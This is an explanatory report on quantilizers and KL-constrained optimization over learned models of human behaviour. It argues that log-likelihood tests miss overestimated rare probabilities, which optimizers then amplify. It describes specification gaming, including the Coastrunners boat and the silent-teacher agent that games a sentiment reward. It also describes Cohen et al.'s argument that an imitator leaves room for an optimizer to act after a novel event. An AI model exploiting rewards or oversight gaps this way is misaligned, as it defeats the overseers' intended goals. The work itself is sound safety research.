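# Why held-out log-likelihood rarely detects a generative model's overestimated rare probabilities

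## Quantilizers, learned models of human action, and the held-out test

A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a utility function and picks at random among the top few percent of some reference distribution, whereas a maximizer takes the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was concerned with utility functions that do not cover everything their operators care about. A maximizer that trades shares for profit may crash the market in the process, because its utility function does not penalize a crash.

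Small versions of this have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. In one, a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. In another, simulated walkers that evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over.

Taylor's remedy, the quantilizer, relies on knowledge that people don't write down. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave a possible failure out of the instructions, but a good teacher's demonstrations will mostly avoid it. So the quantilizer starts from a distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it, and uses the utility function to choose only within limits that this distribution sets.

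### The definition and the guarantee

The base distribution gives action a probability b(a), and the quantilizer gives it probability Q(a). To compute Q, the quantilizer sorts the actions from highest utility to lowest and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches the quantile α. Every action above the cut-off gets Q(a) = b(a)/α. The action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, so that Q adds up to one, and every action below it gets zero.

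Suppose four actions have base probabilities 0.005, 0.015, 0.08 and 0.90, in descending order of utility, and α is 0.01. The best action fills half of the quantile, so the quantilizer takes it half the time. The second-best action fills the other half, and the quantilizer never takes the remaining two. At α = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As α shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have some base probability.

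The guarantee follows in two lines. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/α.

Above the cut-off the two sides are equal, at the cut-off only part of b(a) falls inside the quantile, and below it the left side is zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including a cost that nobody has thought of. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

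Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/α) Σ b(a)c(a).

An α-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/α times the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. MIRI gives this factor as 10 for α = 0.1 and 100 for α = 0.01, and it is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

Taylor also proved that no decision rule satisfying the same cost bound has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A rule that satisfies the bound for every possible cost function must satisfy it when only one action has a cost, and the bound then reduces to Q(a) ≤ b(a)/α. The per-action cap and the cost guarantee are thus the same condition. To maximize expected utility under the cap, a rule must start with the best actions and give each as much probability as the cap allows until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

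Carey writes true performance as the explicit reward plus an implicit reward that the designer left out, and assumes that the demonstrations have an expected implicit reward no worse than −k. The guarantee also requires that the implicit reward is never positive. The quantilizer's expected implicit reward is then no worse than −k/α. If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, there is no such bound, because large hidden gains may have offset large hidden losses in the human data, and the quantilizer may keep the losses and drop the gains.

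Repetition is also a weakness, because a system that quantilizes two decisions independently can make a particular pair of actions up to 1/α² times as likely as the base distribution does. It is therefore best to treat a complete output, such as a whole plan or message, as a single "action".

The most important condition here is that a strategy give no weight to actions with zero base probability. Carey shows that otherwise its performance has no lower bound, because all of the hidden cost could lie in those actions and the demonstrations would never have revealed it. The forum post *when to use quantilization* extends the point to agents that maximize a weighted mixture of utility and imitation. Such agents tend to settle on one fixed action, which can carry unlimited hidden cost. A quantilizer avoids this only because it spreads its choices in proportion to b, and all of its guarantees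 are relative to b.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probability that a person would take each possible action. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which builds on a section of Taylor's paper, describes the natural substitute, which is to train a generative model on human actions and sample from it. The user of a language model would prompt it with the task and a description of a good person who wants to accomplish it, then treat the continuation as a draw from the base distribution.

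Drawing 1,000 samples and returning the best then approximates a quantilizer with α = 0.001. An action can be returned only if it is among the 1,000 samples, and the chance of that is at most 1,000 times b(a), so the same cap holds. Picking at random from the top thousandth of a much larger batch comes closer to the exact definition. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples provides only about ten bits of selection, so the post doubts that the method can compete with using a bigger model. Anyone who wants a quantilizer to do much better than imitation therefore has a reason to make α small, but the post warns that a search reaching further into unlikely samples is more likely to return something that no good human would produce, such as the output of a model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a human biologist.

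Carey built quantilizers from human data and tested them on three simulated tasks: a car between two hills (901 human trajectories), a one-legged hopping robot (3,835) and a pinball game (380). Each quantilizer ranks the recorded trajectories by the explicit reward and learns to imitate only the top fraction. The optimizers gamed the explicit reward on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task on which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points to two sources of error that the theory ignores. The quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself, and each learned policy only approximated Q. The experiments compared scores, so they did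 not measure how far any learned probability was from the human one.

Work on language models has the same structure, but with a different rule for staying close to the base distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats a large language model as a conditional probability distribution over texts, and describes alignment as a search for a policy with high expected reward, subject to a penalty for deviating from that distribution. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) count quantilization as a closely related approach. They also distinguish a policy that people trust from the predictive model that stands in for it. They argue that an imitator must give some probability to any action it hasn't seen enough data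 to rule out, even if the person it imitates would never take that action.

The human distribution p gives the true probabilities with which people choose each action in a given context, and training produces a model p̂ of this distribution. Designers want a guarantee relative to p, but a quantilizer that samples from p̂ has a guarantee relative to p̂.

### Log loss, entropy and forward KL divergence

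The simplest way to obtain p̂ is behaviour cloning, which *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) describes as learning to replicate an expert's policy directly by supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of a context and the action a person took in it. The model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions people took more probable.

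The usual measure is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the action that occurred, expressed in nats. The log loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5 and 4.61 nats if it was 0.01. A language model produces an action one token at a time, so the action's probability is the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities, and its log loss is the sum of their log losses.

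To test the model, developers set aside some human data before training and compute the average log-probability that the trained model gives to those actions. This average is the held-out log-likelihood, the negative of the average log loss. Using held-out data helps detect a model that has merely memorized its training set.

What does the average converge to as the test set grows? Fix a context. People choose action a with probability p(a), so the expected log loss is −Σ p(a) ln p̂(a). Add and subtract Σ p(a) ln p(a):

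−Σ p(a) ln p̂(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p̂(a)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of human choices, H(p), which measures how unpredictable people are even to someone who knows p exactly. The other is the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖p̂). Rearranged, this says

KL(p‖p̂) = expected log loss − H(p).

Forward KL is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, KL(p‖p̂) is at least Σ p(a)[1 − p̂(a)/p(a)], where the sum runs over the actions that people sometimes take. That sum equals one minus the total probability the model gives to those actions, and that total cannot exceed one. Forward KL is zero only when the two distributions agree, so in expectation no model scores better than the human distribution. This justifies training on log loss. The same identity holds for averages over many contexts.

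Every term in the formula is weighted by p(a), so an action that people never take contributes no term of its own, whatever probability the model gives it. The test also yields only the sum of entropy and divergence, and nobody knows the entropy of human behaviour independently. An average loss of 2.001 nats could therefore come from a perfect model of behaviour with an entropy of 2.001 nats, or from a slightly wrong model of behaviour with an entropy of 2 nats.

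Cohen and colleagues point out that a small KL(p‖p̂) is typically all one can expect from imitation, and that it does not ensure that an agent built on the model stays close to the trusted policy. In their proof, the trusted policy never says yes to a yes-or-no choice, the model says yes with some tiny probability, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the forward KL from the trusted policy to the model is tiny. Yet the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes says yes and the trusted policy never does.

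### A model with one excess in a thousand

The same construction, with numbers and a quantilizer added, makes the problem definite. Let A be a set of actions that people take never or very rarely, and let the model be a mixture:

p̂(a) = (1 − δ) p(a) + δ r(a),

where r is a distribution that puts all its probability on A. The model is the human distribution with a small contamination. Outside A it gives every action 99.9 percent of the correct probability, since δ = 0.001. The quantile is α = 0.001 as well, and the utility function ranks the actions in A above all others. One might picture a model of help-desk staff, a utility function that predicts customer satisfaction, and, for A, the replies that grant refunds the company does not allow.

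Human choices have an entropy of 2 nats, and the log loss per action has a standard deviation of 2 nats. A simple distribution has almost exactly these figures if people make one routine choice 63 percent of the time and each of 37 others 1 percent of the time. A perfect model's log loss is 0.46 nats on the routine choice and 4.61 on each of the others, which averages to 2.

In case one, people never take an action in A. In case two, they do so once in 100,000 choices, and r divides its probability within A in the same proportions as people do, so the model overestimates the probability of every action in A by the same factor.

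| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Human probability of A | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Model probability of A | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| Model probability divided by human probability | infinite | about 100 |
| Excess mass | 0.001 | 0.001 (rounded) |

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a far more extreme mixture, in an argument it credits to van den Oord and Dambre. The mixture gives an excellent image model a weight of 1 percent and white noise the other 99 percent. Its log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats per image, while the log-likelihoods of competing models on 32-by-32 images can differ by thousands of nats. Anyone who looked at a handful of samples from that mixture would see the noise. The contaminated model of human action is harder to detect by looking at samples, because 999 of every 1,000 come from the human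 distribution.

But a quantilizer selects the samples with the highest utility, and when α equals δ, the set A is large enough to fill its whole quantile. The contamination raises the expected log loss by only about a thousandth of a nat per action, while the loss on single actions varies by 2 nats. A tester who had only the average log loss on fresh human choices would therefore need a very large sample to tell this model from a perfect one.

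## What a quantilizer does with excess probability

### A bound relative to the model

The cap on each action still holds when the base distribution is the contaminated model, but the probability in it is now the model's:

Q(a) ≤ p̂(a)/α.

The cost bound follows as before, with the model written out as the mixture it is:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/α) [(1 − δ) Σ p(a)c(a) + δ Σ r(a)c(a)].

The sum with p(a) is the average cost of what people do, which the designer has some idea of. The sum with r(a) is the average cost of an action in A, and human data contain almost no information about it because people hardly ever take those actions. Suppose human actions cost 1 unit on average, actions in A cost 10,000, and α is 0.001. The bound is 1,000 with a perfect model and about 11,000 with the contaminated model. A quantilizer whose whole output falls in A has an expected cost of 10,000.

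The forum post *when to use quantilization* states the guarantee in terms of t, the largest ratio between the probability that a strategy gives an action and the probability that the demonstrators give it. A quantilizer with a perfect model has a t of at most 1/α. With a learned model, the ratio for each action is also multiplied by p̂(a)/p(a). In case two, where people take an action in A once in 100,000 choices, that factor is 101, so t goes from 1,000 to about 101,000. In case one, where people never take such an action, t is infinite, and performance has no lower bound, by Carey's result about actions with zero base probability. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply* recommends quantilizers built from language models, but notes that one must trust the predictive model to predict the safe distribution correctly.

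### The share of output that falls in A

How much of the quantilizer's output comes from A depends on how the utility function ranks A. Let s be the fraction of A's model probability that lies inside the top quantile. The quantile then contains δs of probability from A, and the quantilizer divides everything in the quantile by α, so in case one

Q(A) = δs/α.

If utility is unrelated to the model's error, the top quantile contains the same fraction of A as of everything else. That makes s equal to α, and A's share of the output stays at δ. If everything in A outranks every human action, then all of A fits into the quantile as long as δ is no larger than α, and the share is δ/α. Once δ exceeds α, the set A fills the quantile and the share is 1. The worst case is therefore

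Q(A) = min(1, δ/α).

With δ = 0.001, this gives the following shares. For comparison, the last column shows a quantilizer that uses the true human probabilities from case two and a utility function that ranks A highest.

| Quantile α | Model, utility unrelated to the error | Model, A ranked at the top | True human probabilities, A ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
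| 0.001 | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

Every row uses the same model. Its error is a minor problem at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.001 the quantilizer takes only actions that people don't take.

A quantilizer can amplify the probability of A even if the utility function does not put all of A at the top. Suppose the utilities of human actions and of actions in A follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation but different averages. At α = 0.001, if the average in A is one standard deviation higher, A makes up 1.8 percent of the output, or 18 times its share of the model. This rises to 13 percent at two standard deviations and 40 percent at three. If the average in A is one standard deviation lower, A's share drops to about 0.002 percent, and the quantilizer is much safer in this respect than the model it samples from.

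Prompting a language model can produce the same amplification before any ranking. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggested treating a model like GPT-3 as a quantilizer with a very low quantile, equal to the chance that a person would write the prompt. A quantile that low gives only weak guarantees. Conditioning on a prompt divides the joint probability of the prompt and continuation by the probability of the prompt. Suppose one human-written document in a million begins with a certain prompt, and the model gives bad documents that begin with it an excess probability of one in ten million. About 9 percent of the model's continuations will then be bad. A designer who obtains the base distribution by prompting for an unusually good and capable person should expect some of this amplification, because such a prompt is rare in human text.

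### Best-of-n sampling

The practical approximation, drawing n samples and returning the best, amplifies A by nearly as much. It makes each action at most n times as likely as it is under the model, so A's share of the probability is at most nδ.

If everything in A outranks human actions, best-of-n returns something from A whenever at least one of the n samples belongs to it:

Q(A) = 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

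For δ = 0.001, this share is 1.0 percent at n = 10, 9.5 percent at n = 100 and 63 percent at n = 1,000. A quantilizer with α = 0.001 has a share of 100 percent. Best-of-1,000 has a lower share because 37 percent of its batches contain no sample from A. With a larger batch of n = 5,000, the share rises to 99.3 percent.

None of this moves the output far from the model in KL divergence. For n = 1,000, the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives a divergence of 5.9 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses this formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound and includes an example in which the true divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. A model with two equally likely outputs behaves this way, since best-of-n can at most return the better one every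 time. An exact quantilizer has a divergence of ln(1/α) from its base distribution, which is 6.9 nats at α = 0.001. An optimizer can therefore fill its output with the model's mistakes even when its divergence from the model is limited to a few nats.

### Optimizers under a KL penalty

Developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually apply a limit of this kind, as a penalty on KL(policy‖model). If the policy puts a share s of its output into A and otherwise leaves the model's proportions alone, the divergence is

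s ln(s/δ) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − δ)].

With δ = 0.001, the penalty is 2.8 nats for moving half of the output into A and 6.9 nats for moving all of it. The penalty is measured relative to the model only, so it is the same even if people would never take an action in A.

A policy can be close to the model, and the model close to people, while the policy is far from people. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that makes two towns within a mile of a third lie within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 with the previous section's yes-or-no example, using coins that land heads in place of policies that say yes. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads and the model's coin lands heads with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. The forward KL from the trusted coin to the model's is −ln(1 − ε/2), which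 is less than ε, but an agent that copies the model's coin has an infinite divergence from the trusted one.

A short identity shows where the gap comes from:

KL(Q‖p) = KL(Q‖p̂) + Σ Q(a) ln[p̂(a)/p(a)].

The last sum averages the logarithm of the model's overestimate over the actions that the optimizer chooses, whereas an evaluation on held-out data would average it over the actions that people choose. In case two with α = 0.001, the quantilizer is 6.9 nats from the model. The model overestimates the probability of nearly every action the quantilizer takes by about a hundredfold, which adds 4.6 nats and puts the quantilizer 11.5 nats from people. In case one the last sum is infinite.

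Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting total variation distance instead of KL, and argue that this would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Under a limit on it, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the utility function, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability, but a learned model may have very few such actions.

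### Theorem 1 and the Bayesian imitator

So far δ has been an assumption. In their Theorem 1, Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal imitator must have some excess mass, just where an optimizer would look for it. Their imitator predicts human actions by Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of Bayesian reasoning. It averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the data, giving each program a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits) and reweighting the programs as data come in. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x.

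The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and happens now. For example, E could be that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. For any target value v below the best the agent could achieve, the proof constructs a policy that scores above v and stays within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator.

1. Take any program ν in the imitator's mixture. Write a modified program ν′ that behaves exactly like ν until E has happened, and from then on searches for a policy with a value above v and follows it.
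2. The additions to ν have a limited length. They must describe the utility function, the event E, and a number that tells the search when to stop, which is v times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. With a small constant d for the search routine and a few conditional statements, the total is Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits, where ξ stands for that probability.
3. Because ν′ is at most Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the weight of ν.
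4. The two programs have made identical predictions about everything so far, since E had not happened. No amount of data could have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. The same holds for every program in the mixture, so the modified programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight at the moment E happens.
6. From then on, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The theorem divides by log 2 where this argument multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound with natural logarithms.)

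In this report's terms, the modified programs are the contamination, and their combined weight, 2^−Δ, corresponds to δ. An excess mass of 0.001 means Δ is about ten bits.

The bound does not include the amount of human data. More data can only make the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that doesn't need to act quickly can imitate people, saving its KL budget until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then optimize. They compare such events to the new road conditions that self-driving cars still encounter despite enormous amounts of driving data.

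A single quantilizer decision at α = 0.001 multiplies probabilities by at most 1,000, or about ten bits. That is too few to describe a utility function, an event and a search routine, so the theorem does not show that one such decision goes wrong. But the theorem's KL divergence covers the agent's whole future, and ten separate decisions at α = 0.001 can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. Treating a complete plan as one action, already preferable because of the cost guarantee, also limits how much a quantilizer can amplify excess probability of this kind.

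Solomonoff induction also can't be run in practice. Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealization of very careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure in the ideal case should worry people whose systems are getting closer to that ideal. They propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they know of no tractable way to build it.

### The silent teacher

They also tested whether a trained language model, Mixtral-8x7B, leaves similar openings. Mixtral is an open-weight model that has had no reinforcement learning. An agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a separate sentiment classifier scores how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as a reward. The conversation stops at 256 tokens. One would expect a kind and encouraging teacher to earn a high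 reward, though nobody would want a teacher who cares only about that reward.

Cohen and colleagues limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral itself. They first tried the standard method, a constant penalty on divergence for each token. When the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty, the agent never learned anything. They therefore designed a policy network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

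The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many replies fit into 256 tokens if both speakers stay silent. The 20-nat agent used a large part of its budget on its first few turns, establishing a pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent then used more of its budget on a one-time switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat agent had too little budget to change the spacing and could not force the student into silence, but it used almost all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

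GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimization.

| Pair of teachers | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | 88.7% (±3.6) | 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | 84.7% (±4.1) | 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 82.3% (±4.3) | 85.7% (±4.0) |

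Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance of normal behaviour in a long conversation.

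Mixtral may overestimate the probability of a silent teacher, or the pattern may come from real, rare human text. Cohen and colleagues reason that surely fewer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) of the conversations in the training data have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data while staying within 10 nats of the model. They offer this as a guess and did not count such conversations. The guess seems reasonable for carefully written conversations, but less so for text from the web, where transcripts have missing fields and broken formatting, and where two blank lines may well precede a third. The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can adopt a rare pattern with only a small, one-time increase in its divergence from the model, but weaker evidence that people produce the pattern less often than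 the model does.

The theory is also only partly confirmed, as they acknowledge. Their argument requires policies with nearly maximal reward to be simple, but in the experiment silence is simple for reasons other than its reward. They describe both the base model and the reinforcement learning as too weak to validate the theory directly.

Cohen and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The abstract contains the same claims and the same concession that present systems are weak. No independent replication seems to have followed, and the replies are mostly forum comments. Under a LessWrong post about the paper, one commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, where an attacker completely changes an image classifier's answer by changing the image very slightly. The commenter suggests checking whether an output looks normal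 at several scales, such as in a summary as well as token by token, but doubts that unusual outputs would always have improbable summaries. Another commenter objects that staying close to human behaviour stops working as a safety plan once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves.

### When utility and error go together

Adam Jermyn's broader objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* would apply even to a perfect model. He argues that the unlikely outputs that make a quantilizer more powerful than its model also make it more dangerous, and concludes that quantilizing adds little to the usefulness of generative models for alignment. He is right about the cap, because the factor 1/α is the same for a brilliant unlikely action and a catastrophic one.

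In a reply to his post, one reader disputes the comparison. The reader argues that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that does not start from a generative model at all, in cases where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The reader also expects the statistical trade-off to be fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe. The arithmetic gives this some support. If people took an action in A once in 1,000 choices, even a perfect model would give A a probability of 0.001, and a quantilizer with α = 0.001 could choose an action in A every time. Text from the open internet must contain plenty of behaviour that bad. But for a narrow task with careful demonstrators, such as a help desk whose staff never grant forbidden refunds, the model's error may be the larger risk. It is also harder to deal with. Developers can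 search their data for bad demonstrations and remove them, but that doesn't help when the model overestimates the probability of an action that nobody took.

In another reply, a commenter says that the guarantee depends on an upper limit to the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. With the true human distribution, the guarantee only requires the average hidden cost of human actions to be finite. The commenter has a point when the distribution is a learned model, because the bound then also contains the average cost of actions in A, and an upper limit on cost is the most obvious way to control that term.

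Two suggestions in the discussion would reduce the computation needed for selection but not the amplification. One is to train a student model on filtered samples, which avoids drawing a thousand samples for each answer. The student would reproduce A's enlarged share. The other is to train a model repeatedly on its own outputs, asking each time for results in the top 5 percent, so that performance improves gradually. If the model learns only from its selected outputs and A ranks at the top, each round multiplies A's share by up to 20. An excess of 0.1 percent becomes 2 percent after one round, 40 percent after two, and all of the output after three.

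The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives a more hopeful view of staying close to a model. Its author says that bizarre solutions that satisfy the objective were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and have become pretty uncommon with language models. The author suspects that part of the reason is a long trend in reinforcement learning towards limiting changes in the probabilities of actions, but offers this as an impression, without measurements, and concedes that limiting changes in outcomes would be preferable. A commenter replies that the KL term acts mostly on sentences, so it prevents gibberish but still lets a model write long, natural paragraphs that end in blatant cheating on the reward. The silent teacher fits this reply well, since the agent incurred a KL penalty once, for the plan, and every later step was likely under Mixtral.

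Whether the worst case of δ/α is realistic depends on s, the fraction of A that reaches the top quantile. Selection increases A's share whenever s is greater than α, so at α = 0.001 just over 0.1 percent of A is enough. If 99 percent of the excess mass is worthless and 1 percent outranks what people do, A still makes up 1 percent of the output, ten times its share of the model.

What a quantilizer does with excess probability must depend on why the model errs. If the excess is on misspellings, broken sentences and irrelevant answers, a sensible utility function ranks these outputs low and the quantilizer removes them. If the model has failed to rule out simple strategies that people would never use, some of them may rank near the top, because Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton,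 in which a proxy reward agreed closely with a "real" reward on a model's ordinary outputs. As optimizing the proxy moved the policy away from the model, the real reward followed a curve that bends downwards. So at moderate KL divergences, optimizers do find bad outputs that score well. The experiment does not establish how often people produce such outputs.

The utility function can also be at fault. People avoid some high-scoring actions because they cause harms that the utility function omits, and Taylor designed the quantilizer for such actions. When a model gives one of these actions more probability than people do, it overestimates an action that scores high and causes the harm people were avoiding.

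A commenter under *Explained Simply* proposes sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles of utility instead of from the top 10 percent. This would work perfectly if all of A ranked at the very top, because A holds only 0.1 percent of the model's probability and would fall entirely within the discarded top 5 percent. Another commenter doubts that it would help much, because the lower band would usually contain bad actions too. The cap supports this doubt, since A's share of any band that holds a fraction α of the model's probability can be as large as δ/α. The designer would therefore have to know where in the ranking the model's errors lie.

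## What log loss and other proper scoring rules charge for excess probability

A model that gives probability to actions people never take has less left for the actions they do take, and log loss registers the error only through that shortage. In case one the model gives every human action 1 − δ times its true probability. The log loss on each human choice, routine or unusual, therefore rises by the same amount:

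−ln[(1 − δ)p(a)] − [−ln p(a)] = −ln(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.001 this is 0.0010005 nats. The increase is the same for every choice, so it equals the average increase, which is the forward KL divergence.

The formula does not include r, the distribution of the excess within A, so the penalty is a thousandth of a nat whether the excess is all on one forbidden refund or spread over a million kinds of gibberish. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the action that occurred, a property called locality. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a short proof that log loss and its rescaled versions are the only differentiable proper scoring rules with this property.

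The calculation also gives a guarantee. A model with probability δ on actions people never take has only 1 − δ for everything else, and if it divides that remainder wrongly, its log loss rises further. So −ln(1 − δ) is the least it can pay, and

p̂(A) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p‖p̂)).

If a designer somehow knew that the divergence was 0.001 nats, they could conclude that the model gave all never-taken actions together at most 0.1 percent of its probability. At α = 0.1 those actions could then fill at most 1 percent of a quantilizer's output, which would be reassuring. At α = 0.001 the same bound would allow them to fill all of it.

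In case two the penalty is slightly smaller, about 0.00095 nats, because a person takes an action in A once in 100,000 choices, and the contaminated model's log loss is then 4.6 nats lower than a perfect model's.

### Whether log loss punishes underestimates more

People who train generative models often say that log loss penalizes a model severely for missing something in the data and hardly at all for inventing something. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) makes this argument by examining the expression inside the forward KL divergence, p ln(p/p̂), at a single point. The expression grows to infinity where the data have some probability and the model's probability approaches zero. It goes to zero where the model has some probability and the data's approaches zero, so the paper concludes that the penalty for generating fake-looking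 samples is "extremely low". *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, similarly says that minimizing forward KL favors models that put high probability wherever data occur, while minimizing reverse KL favors models that put low probability wherever they don't.

The trouble with reading costs off p ln(p/p̂) is that the expression is negative wherever the model overestimates. In case two it comes to −0.000046 for the set A, as if the error earned a small reward. The real cost turns up elsewhere in the sum, at the human actions that lost probability. To attribute it to the action responsible, add p̂ − p to each term. Both distributions sum to one, so these additions cancel and the total is unchanged, but each action's charge is now

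p ln(p/p̂) − p + p̂,

which is never negative and is zero only when p̂ = p. For an action people never take, the charge is simply p̂, the probability the model gives it.

If a model overestimates an action's true probability ε by a factor r, so that p̂ = rε, the charge is ε(r − 1 − ln r). If it underestimates ε by the same factor, so that p̂ = ε/r, the charge is ε(ln r − 1 + 1/r). The other actions each gain or lose a little probability, which adds almost nothing when rε is small.

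| Factor r | Overestimate, charge divided by ε | Underestimate, charge divided by ε | Ratio of the two charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.6 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 | 168 |

For the same true probability and the same factor, an overestimate therefore always adds more to the expected log loss than an underestimate does, which is the reverse of the saying. At a factor of 100, it adds 26 times as much.

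Log loss penalizes underestimating a rare action's probability more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose people take an action once in 1,000 choices and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000. The error adds 0.0036 nats per choice to the expected log loss. If people take it once in 100,000 choices and the model gives it one in 1,000, the error adds 0.0009 nats, about a quarter as much. The misplaced probability is the same in both cases, but the underestimated action occurs a hundred times more often.

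The saying is right only about the limits of the two penalties. Adding contamination raises expected log loss by at most −ln(1 − δ), whatever the contamination consists of, because the mixture gives every human action at least 1 − δ times its true probability. The penalty for an underestimate has no limit, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people do. For rare actions, though, this penalty grows extremely slowly as the estimate falls. If people take an action once in 100,000 choices, the model would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹ before the expected penalty reached the thousandth of a nat in case one.

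The difference in limits matters most when a model can't fit the data. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, fit a single bell curve to data from two separate ones. Minimizing forward KL gives a wide, flat curve that covers both groups and puts considerable probability in the empty region between them, which they call the data void. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* contains a very similar experiment with the same result. A narrow curve would give some data almost no probability, making the loss very large, while the wide curve's excess probability in the gap adds only a bounded amount. So the saying is a fair guide to which error a limited model will make, even though it is wrong about how much a given error adds to the loss.

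Ji and colleagues also expect a very unlikely text to cause a huge update during training, because the gradient of log loss on a sampled text is the gradient of the model's probability for that text divided by the probability itself. This overstates the effect for a language model's next-token probabilities. The model uses a softmax function to convert a score for each token into a probability, and the softmax's gradient contains a factor equal to that probability, which cancels the division. The upward push on the score of the token that occurred is therefore never more than one. Each token that did not occur gets a downward push equal to its probability, so the combined push on a set of these tokens that holds 0.001 of the model's probability is 0.001.

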